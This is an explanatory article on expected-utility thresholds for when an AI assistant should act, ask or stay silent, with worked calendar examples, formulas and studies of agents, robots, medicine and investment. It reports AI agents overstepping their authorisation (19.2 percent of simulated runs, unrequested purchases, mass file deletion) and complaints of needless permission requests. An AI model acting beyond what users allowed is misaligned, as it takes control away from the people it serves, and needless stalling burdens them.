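# When an AI Assistant Should Act, Ask or Stay Silent: Setting Expected-Utility Thresholds When Errors Cost Users Unequally

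## The choice between acting, asking and staying silent

An AI assistant is often unsure what its user wants. It can then act on its best guess, ask, or do nothing. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and write to their calendar, and a colleague emails the user to propose reviewing the budget on Thursday afternoon. The assistant could create a calendar entry, ask whether the user wants one, or leave the user alone, since the user may plan to decline, may have already noted the meeting, or may prefer to keep the calendar by hand. Any of these choices can be a mistake, and some mistakes harm the user more than others.

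Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a method for such cases. The assistant estimates how likely the user is to want the action, assigns a value to each possible outcome, and takes the option that does best on average. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this method to almost exactly the email problem above in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program may take the next step.

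### LookOut

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories by their words) estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut combined the estimated probability with an assessment of costs and benefits to choose whether to wait and leave the user to work Outlook by hand, open a dialogue to ask what the user wanted, or act. When it acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save.

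Several of the paper's twelve design principles bear on this choice. Horvitz wants designers to estimate the program's uncertainty about the user's goals and use it to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting. The program should be able to resolve important doubts by asking the user, but it should take into account the bother of a needless question. Users should be able to dismiss an unwanted service easily. With LookOut, they could close the message or say "not now", and a question that got no answer went away after a while. A program that is uncertain should do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not find a definite day and hour in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to make the appointment.

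Horvitz describes a working prototype but gives no figures for how often it guessed right or whether it helped people get through their email faster. His way of setting up the problem has lasted. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) still have the agent choose among staying silent, asking and acting. They add a fourth option, assisting, which covers suggestions and drafts that the user can reject.

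### Probabilities, utilities and thresholds

The goal probability is the assistant's probability, given what it has observed, that the user wants the action it has in mind. A utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for the user. Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from zero to one, though any scale would do, because only the relative distances between outcomes affect the choice. For a decision between acting and not acting there are four outcomes, and the option of asking adds two more. In the calendar case they look like this:

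| | The user wants the entry | The user does not want the entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Right action: the entry appears and the user did nothing for it | Wrong action: the user has to notice the entry and delete it |
| **Ask** | The user says yes and gets the entry, after dealing with a question | The user says no and gets no entry, after dealing with a question |
| **Stay silent** | Missed help: the user types the entry, or forgets the meeting | Nothing happens, as the user would wish |

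A wrong action is acting when the user did not want the action, also called a false alarm or false positive. Missed help is staying silent when the user did want the action, which statisticians would call a miss or a false negative. The question cost is the time and attention a question takes from the user, plus the delay it causes, whatever the answer.

If the assistant knew whether the user wanted the entry, it would normally do better to create it or stay silent than to ask. Asking is worth considering only because the assistant doesn't know. A question is slightly worse than the best choice in either case, but it avoids both creating an unwanted entry and failing to create a wanted one.

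The assistant calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome in its row by the probability of that column and adding the results. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility. (If the outcomes are measured as losses, the sum is an expected loss and the assistant takes the option with the lowest.) As the goal probability rises, acting looks better and silence looks worse. If the assistant can't ask, it acts above the goal probability at which the two are equally good, called the action threshold, and stays silent below it. If it can ask, there are usually two thresholds. Silence gives way to asking at the lower one, and asking gives way to acting at the upper one. Simple arithmetic on the utilities gives all three thresholds.

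These thresholds depend on the situation, so the same user can need different ones at different times. In Horvitz's examples, someone deep in another task suffers more from an unwanted window, which raises the probability an assistant should require before acting. A larger screen lowers that probability because the window covers less of what the user is looking at. Being in a hurry also lowers it, since a rushed user loses more when help fails to arrive. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen directly still implies some view of how bad each kind of error is. For example, a user who tells the assistant to act only when it is nearly certain is implicitly treating wrong actions as much worse than missed help.

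### Two asymmetries that are easy to confuse

Errors cost users unequally when a wrong action and missed help do different amounts of harm. If creating the calendar entry also sends invitations to everyone on the email, an unwanted entry means apologizing to them, while missed help still means only a little typing. The assistant should therefore need more confidence before it acts. Silence can also be the more harmful error. If an airline's message moves tomorrow's flight forward by three hours, the assistant should speak up even on fairly weak evidence that the user has not taken the change in.

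People also tend to feel a failure more strongly than a success of the same size, even when the two kinds of error are equally large. If deleting an unwanted entry takes exactly as long as typing a wanted one, a wrong action wastes as many minutes as a right action saves, and as many as the user loses when the assistant fails to help. The user may well still resent the minutes lost more than they appreciate the minutes saved. The failure weight is the factor by which a user counts a loss from a wrong action more heavily than an equally large benefit from a right one.

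There is good general evidence for an effect of this kind, which economists and psychologists study as loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. They found that losses counted 1.955 times as much as gains on average, with a 95 percent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. That average covers many kinds of study in several disciplines and may not apply to calendar entries.

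*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot during construction tasks. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials successfully, then dropped to 57.0 when it failed. The drop of 19.5 points was well above the gain of 11.2, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that failures affect trust more than successes do. The failure came after the success, when trust had further to fall, and the two events may not have been equally large.

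The harm done by a wrong action and the failure weight are easy to confuse because a high value of either is a reason to make the assistant more hesitant. A user who complains that an assistant is too pushy might be reporting either one, but they call for different responses. A designer can reduce the harm of a wrong action, for instance by adding an undo button or holding invitations back until the user confirms. A failure weight describes the user's reaction, and how far an assistant should defer to it is open to question, because a very cautious assistant will withhold help that would have saved the user time overall. If a designer asks users how bad an unwanted entry feels, their answers probably already include their stronger reaction to failures, so multiplying those answers by a failure weight counts that reaction twice.

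### Agents that do more than open a window

At most, LookOut opened a calendar and filled in a form that the user still had to save, so a wrong guess caused only brief annoyance. In *DelegationBench*, which tests when agents should ask first, Pochampally (2026) notes that agents now send emails, edit calendars, move files, place orders and change code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts consequential actions into four groups: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Users usually cannot undo these actions by closing a window.

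Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor whose shopping agent bought 72 eggs when eggs were not on the list. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a more serious case, in which a coding agent allegedly wiped out a developer's work in that time. Single cases are weak evidence of how often agents make errors, but when the payments company Visa tested shopping agents, they failed nearly half the time, according to Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*. Not every failed shopping task ends in an unwanted purchase.

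The wider range of actions also means that an agent needs more than one threshold. Pochampally gives the example instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent might move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The instruction and the evidence about what the user wants are the same in both cases, but a mistake is much worse if the image can't be restored, so permanent deletion needs a higher goal probability.

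Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how people react to this difference in a small experiment, reported in *Assistant or Actor?*. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each. For planning a two-day schedule, they rated their trust at 3.85 on average and their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 2.55. For drafting and sending an email to a professor, the averages were 3.10 and 4.65. All 20 named the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still felt it should have stopped for a review.

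That last case is somewhat hard to place in the outcome table. The student wanted the email sent, so on a simple reading the agent was in the left-hand column and did the right thing. But that column must include only cases where the user wants the agent to take this step, in this form, without checking. The case also suggests that agents have more than one reason to ask questions. LookOut asked to find out what the user wanted. Pochampally separates asking for a missing fact from asking for permission, which an agent may need even when it has every fact.

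An action that nobody requested can still be one the user wants. In one of Pochampally's matched pairs of test cases, the same calendar edit follows either an instruction to move a meeting to 3 PM or a request to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. Across twelve such pairs, the three students who labelled the cases voted to let the agent act 80.6 percent of the time when the user had asked for the action, and 52.8 percent of the time when the user had asked only for something narrower. Three labellers are a small sample, but the nearly even split in the second case is consistent with real uncertainty about what the user wants.

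AI agents sometimes go beyond what their users have authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, ran four AI models through 286 simulated tasks and found that the agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The tasks were developed from documented cases of overreach, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. This does not establish that asking caused the difference, since an agent that stops to ask may be more careful in other ways too.

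Users complain about too many questions as well as too few. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts. Of these, 4.2 percent described agents taking consequential steps without asking, 7.5 percent described work outside the scope of the task, and 1.2 percent described needless requests for permission or input. These shares are not error rates, because people post about what upset them. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a kind of failure came up on Reddit and how many of those users had met it. The count also leaves out occasions when an agent stayed silent and the user would have been glad of an offer of help, because every post starts from a task the user had already handed over.

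## Calculating the thresholds from the costs

Suppose that, in the calendar example, creating the entry also sends an invitation to everyone on the email. If the user didn't want the entry, they have to cancel the meeting and write to the people who have already accepted, which takes 20 minutes. If they did want it and the assistant stays silent, they spend 5 minutes typing it in and adding the guests themselves. Answering a question takes the user 1 minute, including the time to return to what they were doing. These figures are illustrative, but the same formulas work with measured ones.

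### Acting or staying silent

Leave the question out for the moment. Let p be the goal probability, F the cost of a wrong action and M the cost of missed help. Acting costs the user something only if they did not want the entry, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)F. Silence costs something only if they did want it, so the expected cost of silence is pM. The two are equal at the action threshold:

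p* = F/(F + M)

With F = 20 and M = 5, the threshold is 20/25, or 0.80. At a goal probability of 0.90, acting loses the user 2 minutes on average and staying silent loses 4.5, so the assistant should create the entry. At 0.60, acting loses 8 minutes on average and staying silent loses 3, so the assistant should stay silent even though the user probably wants the entry.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The assistant should act when the odds that the user wants the action are better than F to M, here four to one.

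*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which Horvitz coauthored, builds test cases on this formula. Their thresholds run from 0.91, when a wrong action costs ten times as much as a missed one, down to 0.09, when the ratio is reversed. One case concerns whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worth offering once the probability of dropping out passes about 9 percent. Other cases leave out one of the two costs. The right response is then to make no decision, because one cost alone does not determine a threshold. For the same reason, a designer who has worked out only the cost of wrong actions cannot yet set a threshold.

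Small language models often fail at this arithmetic, even though it is simple. Yamin and colleagues tested models with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters and found that their actions did not fit the probabilities they stated, and that those probabilities changed when the prompt included costs. Training on worked decisions helped substantially. A designer can also take only the probability from the model and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold.

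### Starting from utilities instead of costs

Horvitz gave a utility to each of the four outcomes, where the formula above uses only two costs. The two versions give the same threshold. In his version, acting and staying silent are equally good when

p × u(right action) + (1 − p) × u(wrong action) = p × u(missed help) + (1 − p) × u(welcome silence)

Moving the terms with p to one side and the terms with 1 − p to the other gives

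p × [u(right action) − u(missed help)] = (1 − p) × [u(welcome silence) − u(wrong action)]

The left bracket is M and the right bracket is F. Each measures how much worse an error is than the best outcome available in the same state, meaning whether or not the user wants the action. On Horvitz's scale from zero to one, a designer might give a right action 1.0, missed help 0.8, welcome silence 0.9 and a wrong action 0.1. Then M is 0.2, F is 0.8 and the threshold is again 0.80. Adding 0.1 to both utilities for the state where the user doesn't want the action would not change the threshold, because the assistant cannot affect which state the user is in.

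A designer can easily count the same benefit twice. For example, they might count 5 minutes saved when the assistant acts correctly and the same 5 minutes lost when it fails to help. This raises M to 10 and lowers the threshold to 0.67, so the assistant would send invitations when it should have stayed silent.

Scoring schemes that reward success give the same formula, provided the reward is counted only once. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studies agents that turn clinical questions into database queries. For an answerable question, a correct reply scores 1 point, a wrong one loses a set penalty, and withholding the reply scores 0. Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for delivering a reply. The penalty of 4 matches the calendar example, where the wrong action is also four times as bad as missed help.

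### Adding a question

The assistant can also ask, at a cost of q. We assume for now that the user always answers correctly and that the assistant then does the right thing, so asking costs q whether or not the user wants the entry. Unreliable answers would make a question worth less.

Asking is better than silence when q is less than pM, and better than acting when q is less than (1 − p)F. This gives the two thresholds:

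Lower threshold = q/M

Upper threshold = 1 − q/F

In the calendar example they are 1/5 = 0.20 and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The assistant should stay silent below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.95, and create the entry above 0.95. The expected costs, in minutes, show where the best choice changes:

| Goal probability | Stay silent | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1 | 18 | Stay silent |
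| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 16 | Silence and asking tie |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 1 | 1 | Asking and acting tie |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 1 | 0.2 | Act |

The old threshold of 0.80 now falls in the middle of the range for asking. At that point acting and silence both cost 4 minutes on average, and a question costs 1. This is also where a question helps most, because the cheaper of the other two options is at its most expensive. A question that costs more than 4 minutes would therefore never be the best choice. In general, asking is worth having as an option only if

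q < FM/(F + M)

The right-hand side is always smaller than both F and M. So however damaging a wrong action might be, the assistant should leave a 5-minute job to the user rather than take up 6 minutes of their time with questions.

Some systems cannot stay silent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers decisions that a language model can either carry out or pass to a person. It proves that the model should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of escalating and w is the cost of a wrong decision. This is the upper threshold again, and there is no lower one because someone must decide every case.

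Voice assistants show why F has to be measured against the best outcome in the same state. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) notes that a voice agent can be wrong about whether someone was speaking to it, who was speaking, and what they said. If it is 95 percent confident of each, the probability that it is right about all three is only about 0.86. In the paper's example, a right action is worth 1 and asking a question first subtracts 0.3, so 0.86 is enough to act only if a wrong action does no more than about 1.1 of damage. The upper threshold gives the same cutoff if F is 2.1. The extra 1 makes sense when the user wanted something else done, because the wrong action also leaves that request unfulfilled. It doesn't apply when the user wanted nothing done and the assistant added a calendar entry, because the only loss is the damage from the entry itself.

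### When a wrong action costs more

Suppose the invitations go to clients, and sorting out an unwanted one takes an hour. F then triples to 60, which raises the action threshold to 0.92 and the upper threshold to 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.20 because it separates silence from asking, and neither can result in an unwanted invitation. The table compares this with changes in the other two costs.

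| | Action threshold, without questions | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures (F = 20, M = 5, q = 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Wrong action costs 60 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Missed help costs 10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Question costs 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

So when a wrong action would do more harm, the assistant should ask more often, but not stay silent more often. Raising the threshold for acting from 0.95 to 0.98 cuts the allowed chance of error by two-thirds, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 60. An assistant that cannot ask instead stays silent when its probability of being right is between 0.80 and 0.92, where it used to act.

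If an assistant can ask, it would be a mistake to make it more reserved across the board after it sends embarrassing invitations. On 100 emails with a goal probability of 0.50, the user would lose 250 minutes on average if the assistant stayed silent and 100 if it asked, whether a wrong action wastes 20 minutes or 60. This assumes that users answer reliably. If they sometimes click "yes" without reading, a question can also lead to a wrong action, and a higher F then raises the lower threshold as well.

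### When needless questions cost more

The utility a user loses by being asked a question may depend on the answer. A user who was about to put the meeting in their calendar loses little by saying yes, but one who had no such intention has to stop, work out what the assistant is talking about, and return to their work.

Let a be the cost of a question when the user wants the action and b the cost when they do not. The expected cost of asking is then pa + (1 − p)b. Setting this equal to the cost of silence, pM, and to the cost of acting, (1 − p)F, gives

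Lower threshold = b/(M − a + b)

Upper threshold = (F − b)/(F − b + a)

If a and b both equal q, these reduce to the simpler formulas. Asking is now worthwhile when a/M + b/F < 1. The cost of a welcome question as a fraction of the cost of missed help, plus the cost of a needless question as a fraction of the cost of a wrong action, must be less than 1.

In the calendar example, suppose a stays at 1 minute for a useful question, but a needless question costs 3 minutes. The lower threshold rises from 0.20 to 3/7, or 0.43, while the upper threshold barely moves, from 0.95 to 0.94. At a goal probability of 0.30, asking now costs 2.4 minutes on average and silence costs 1.5, so the assistant should no longer ask. The lower threshold moves much more because most questions asked at low goal probabilities are needless.

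Users' complaints can help a designer decide which threshold to check. If users complain about unwanted actions, the upper threshold may be too low. If they complain that the assistant keeps asking about things they never meant to do, the lower threshold may be too low, and the designer can recheck the value set for the cost b.

### More than three options

An assistant usually has more than three options. It could ask a shorter question, add an entry without inviting anyone, or prepare the invitations and wait. The calculation is the same for any number of options, because each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the goal probability p. The line runs from the option's utility if the user does not want the action (p = 0) to its utility if they do (p = 1). At any value of p, the best option is the one with the highest line.

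Tang and colleagues set out this rule in general form. If option i has utility u_i at p = 0 and its utility changes by d_i as p goes from 0 to 1, its line crosses that of option j at

p = (u_i − u_j)/(d_j − d_i)

A crossing is a threshold only if it lies between 0 and 1 and no other option's line is higher at that point. In the calendar example, with costs as negative utilities, silence starts at 0 and falls by 5, asking stays at −1, and acting starts at −20 and rises by 20. The formula gives crossings at 0.20 for silence and asking, 0.80 for silence and acting, and 0.95 for asking and acting. The line for asking is higher at 0.80, so only 0.20 and 0.95 are thresholds.

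The assistant could also make a tentative entry that sends no invitations. If the user needs half a minute to confirm a wanted entry and 2 minutes to notice and remove an unwanted one, the line for this option starts at −2 and rises by 1.5. It overtakes asking at a probability of 0.67, and acting overtakes it at 0.97. The assistant should then stay silent up to 0.20, ask up to 0.67, make a tentative entry up to 0.97, and send the invitations above that.

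An additional option can also be useless. If removing an unwanted tentative entry took 12 minutes, the tentative entry would be better than asking only at probabilities above 0.96 and better than acting only at probabilities below 0.94. No probability meets both conditions, so the assistant should never use it, even though it looks like a sensible compromise between asking and acting.

Tang and colleagues also prove that if the options are ordered by slope, from the steepest fall to the steepest rise, the best choice only moves forward through that order as p increases. Each option is therefore best over at most one continuous range of p. The designer has to work out the order from the costs, because asking, assisting and acting have no fixed order.

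Tang and colleagues stress that a fixed threshold on p may not give the best choice if something other than p also varies from case to case. Suppose the assistant is 97 percent sure that the user wants a calendar entry but can't tell whether the email means this Thursday or next. The goal probability is above the upper threshold, but the invitations could well go out for the wrong day. The assistant has to either treat the date as part of the action, which lowers p, or keep track of more than one kind of doubt.

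### More than one kind of doubt

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, takes the approach of keeping several kinds of doubt apart, for robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible (perhaps because the robot lacks a tool) or unsafe. The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. Derner assigns a loss to each combination:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
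|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Execute** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| **Ask** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers reflect the operator's priorities, not measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2, higher than for other questions, because a person who insists might persuade the robot to carry it out. The robot first estimates the probability of each of the four conditions. For each action's row, it multiplies each loss by the matching probability and adds the results. It then takes the action with the lowest total.

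If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the earlier formulas apply, with refusal replacing silence. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 (F), refusing a clear one costs 4 (M), and asking costs 1 if the instruction is clear (a) and 2 if it is unsafe (b). The robot should refuse when the probability that the instruction is clear is below 2/5, execute when it is above 18/19, or about 0.95, and ask in between. If the doubt is between clear and infeasible, the thresholds are 1/4 and 2/3. If it is between clear and ambiguous, the robot executes above 5/6 and otherwise asks. It never refuses, because asking costs less than refusing whether the instruction is clear or ambiguous.

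When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". Two instructions can therefore call for different actions even if they are equally likely to be clear, a difference that a single confidence score would miss. Suppose both are 90 percent likely to be clear. If the first has a 4 percent chance of being ambiguous, 4 percent of being infeasible and 2 percent of being unsafe, the weighted sum is 0.64, which is below 0.90, so the robot should go ahead. If the second has chances of 2, 2 and 6 percent, the sum is 1.22, which is above 0.90, so the robot should ask.

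A larger loss for a wrong action also has the same effect here. Raising the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 raises the weight on "unsafe" from 18 to 98. The robot then asks about some instructions it would previously have executed, but it refuses no more instructions than before because the rule for refusing doesn't change.

Derner tested the method on written instructions, with no physical robot, using three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has the language model classify an instruction ten times and also score it for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions then combines the answers. CATWAY's average loss on 441 other household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the models simply chose between executing, asking and refusing,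 and 0.57 when the prompt also gave them the table of losses and told them to minimise the expected loss.

That is reasonable evidence for calculating the decision outside the model, but it has weaknesses. CATWAY had labelled examples to learn from and needed eleven model responses per instruction, while the prompts needed one. The score was the loss that CATWAY is built to minimise. Derner also chose the final set of candidate versions after seeing test results. In each of two further tests, one with new robot settings and one with smart-home instructions written by other researchers, CATWAY was significantly better than the prompt with the loss table in only two of the six model configurations.

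CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model. The prompt with the loss table executed unsafe instructions in only four of 852 decisions, so the difference could be due to chance. CATWAY carried out only 72 percent of the clear household instructions, compared with 92 percent for the plain prompt. This caution is roughly what we should expect when an unsafe action is assigned a loss of 20 and a needless question a loss of 1.

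A version of CATWAY that relied on the ten classifications alone never executed a clear instruction in two of the six configurations. The models usually gave the same classification all ten times, which leaves open how much probability to keep for the other three conditions. If that remainder is split evenly, then under Derner's losses the robot should execute after ten "clear" votes only if the probability that the instruction is clear is more than about 0.89. The fitted probability was below this in those two configurations. Small differences in the estimate can have large effects when many cases are close to a threshold.

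### The same thresholds in classification, medicine and investment

Researchers in other fields had derived such thresholds before Horvitz, whose 1999 paper cites neither of the two earlier cases below. In pattern recognition, Chow asked when a program that labels items should decline to label one, for example to let a person look at it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If any wrong label costs 1 and declining costs c, the program should choose the positive label when the probability that the item is positive is above 1 − c, choose the negative label when that probability is below c, and decline in between. These are the lower and upper thresholds with F = M = 1 and q = c. The condition for asking to be worthwhile then becomes c < 1/2.

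The paper points out that under Chow's rule, if c is 0.2, once a program has established that the probability is above 0.8, it does not need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. Similarly, the calendar assistant can mistake a goal probability of 0.40 for 0.70 without harm, because it should ask in both cases. But if it mistakes 0.93 for 0.97, it will send invitations when it should have asked.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, Pauker and Kassirer first described a threshold for treating without further tests in 1975. They added the option of testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test and follow the result between the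 two. Their formulas also account for wrong test results. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two thresholds as the original threshold split in two.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, gives the example of a patient who may have a deep vein clot. A patient with a clot has a 10 percent risk of dying in the short term without treatment and a 2 percent risk with it. For a patient without a clot, treatment carries a 1 percent risk of fatal bleeding. Missed treatment therefore adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death and needless treatment adds 1, so without a test, the doctor should treat if the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or 11.1 percent. If a definitive test with a 0.2 percent risk of death is available, the doctor should use it when the probability is between a lower threshold of 0.2/8, or 2.5 percent, and an upper threshold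 of 1 − 0.2/1, or 80 percent.

Here failing to act is much worse than acting needlessly, the reverse of the calendar example. The doctor should test almost anyone in whom a clot is a real possibility and, if the test isn't available, should treat even a patient who very probably has no clot.

Habbema also shows how to set a threshold when benefits and harms are uncertain. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the harm of needless treatment, the threshold for treating without a test lies between about 6 and 16 percent. The decision is clear unless the probability of a clot falls within that range, where the decision can depend on other considerations. Similarly, for the assistant, if a wrong action wastes between 15 and 30 minutes of the user's time, the upper threshold lies between 0.93 and 0.97 and the lower threshold does not change. A designer with only a rough idea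 of F can therefore still be sure about most cases.

Yao developed a further version, called three-way decisions, in which the choices are to accept, reject or defer. Its six losses, one for each choice in each of two states, give the thresholds with separate question costs a and b. Derner uses Yao's formulas for the cases with two conditions. Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, prove that whenever there is a range for deferring, it contains the threshold for choosing between accepting and rejecting alone. So if there is a range where the assistant should ask, the action threshold falls within it.

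Writing the thresholds as odds shows why the action threshold lies between the other two. The odds are (F − b)/a at the upper threshold and b/(M − a) at the lower one. Adding the numerators and adding the denominators gives F/M, the odds at the action threshold, and a fraction formed this way always lies between the original two. In the calendar example, the odds are 19 to 1 at the upper threshold, 1 to 4 at the lower one, and 20 to 5 at the action threshold.

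Liu and colleagues apply the method to eight hypothetical types of oilfield with different costs and revenues. For one type, the thresholds are 0.11 and 0.20, so an investor should go ahead even when the chance of oil is only slightly above 20 percent. For another, they are 0.62 and 0.65, so the investor should study the field further only when the chance is between 62 and 65 percent. At a 35 percent chance of oil, the thresholds favour investing in two of the eight types, studying three further and passing on the other three.

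## Measuring how much users mind each kind of error

In the calendar example, the user loses 20 minutes to a wrong action, 5 minutes to missed help and 1 minute to a question. A designer can check these assumptions by timing how long people take to cancel an unwanted meeting or type in one that the assistant missed. But these times don't include the embarrassment of inviting clients to a meeting that isn't happening, or the irritation of a question that interrupts other work. To include those, the designer needs evidence of how much users mind them.

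The thresholds depend only on the ratios between F, M and q, so the costs can be measured in minutes, dollars or points on a rating scale, as long as all three use the same unit. This is hard in practice because most methods measure only one or two of the costs, and dividing dollars from one study by ratings from another does not give a usable ratio.

### Asking users for utilities or thresholds

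LookOut's users could enter utilities for the outcomes or set the two thresholds themselves. A designer can work backwards from thresholds to costs by rearranging the formulas:

M = q/(lower threshold)

F = q/(1 − upper threshold)

A user who chooses thresholds of 0.20 and 0.95 is treating missed help as 5 times as bad as a question and a wrong action as 20 times as bad, which are the ratios in the calendar example. With an upper threshold of 0.99, a wrong action would be 100 times as bad as a question, and with 0.90 it would be only 10 times as bad. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between being 95 and 99 percent sure, so a threshold that a user sets directly may work well enough as a setting but is a poor measure of how much the user minds each error.

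Utilities have a similar problem when users rate two outcomes close together. In the earlier example with utilities from zero to one, rating missed help 0.9 instead of 0.8 would halve M and raise the action threshold from 0.80 to 0.89. A user may not have thought hard about whether missed help deserved 0.8 or 0.9.

A simpler control uses no numbers. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, gave some users of a scheduling assistant a slider that ran from fewer detections, with some meeting requests missed, to more detections, with more false ones. In their first study, 87 percent of the people who saw the slider moved it, and people who had it felt more in control than those without it (5.62 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale). The setting shows which kind of error a user would rather avoid, but not how many times worse they consider it than the other,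 because they choose between descriptions without knowing how many errors of each kind to expect.

People may also be wrong about what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared when people said they wanted unprompted help drafting emails with how they actually behaved, and found a mismatch. It recommends learning from behaviour instead of surveys. This is a reason to check what users say about how much they mind each kind of error against other evidence, although the study concerns when people want help and does not show that they misjudge how much they mind errors.

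### Asking what users would pay to avoid an interruption

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, measured the cost of interruptions in dollars. They recorded people working in their offices with a camera and microphone, and logged their computer activity and calendars. Participants then watched the video of themselves and marked when an interruption would have had a high, medium or low cost. For each level, participants stated how much they would pay to avoid a phone call, a visual alert, or an alert with sound.

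A statistical model learned to estimate the probability of each cost level from the recorded data. Weighting each level's dollar value by its probability gives the expected cost. Suppose a user would pay $4 to avoid a call when the cost is high, $1 when medium and 20 cents when low. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected cost of a call is $2.34.

Horvitz and Apacible report detailed results for two people. Each person's own model identified the right level 73 and 64 percent of the time, compared with 53 and 37 percent for always guessing that person's most common level. When they applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 32 and 28 percent, below that baseline. A model built from three people's data, including the two being tested, was right 55 and 66 percent of the time. Two people are too few to establish how much users differ in general, but the results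 are a reason not to assume that question costs measured on a few colleagues apply to everyone.

*Bayesphone* (2005) uses the same approach for phone calls during meetings. Users rate how disruptive a ringing phone would be in each meeting on their calendars (high, medium or low) and state how much they would pay to avoid it at each level.

These dollar figures estimate q and the part of F that comes from the disturbance itself. They do not cover the harm of an unwanted invitation or of missed help. A designer could estimate those harms by also asking what the user would pay to avoid them. If someone would pay $0.50 to avoid a question and $2.50 to avoid typing in an entry, the lower threshold is 0.50/2.50, or 0.20.

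No money changes hands, so the answers depend on how well people can imagine paying. Wealthier users will also tend to name larger sums, so averaging the dollar amounts over many people would give their answers more weight. It is better to work out each person's ratio before averaging, because the effect of wealth cancels out of the ratio.

Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, measured disruption by behaviour instead. They interrupted people at different points in a task and recorded how long they took to resume it. A designer can add this time to the time spent reading and answering a question. This measure leaves out annoyance, so it is probably a lower limit on q for users who dislike being interrupted.

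### Asking people to rate described errors

In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) designed a survey to find out which errors people would rather put up with before a system is built. They described an application and asked people to imagine it at 16 levels of accuracy, combining four levels of precision with four of recall (0.5, 0.66, 0.833 and 1 for each). Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of real events that the system catches, so misses lower it.

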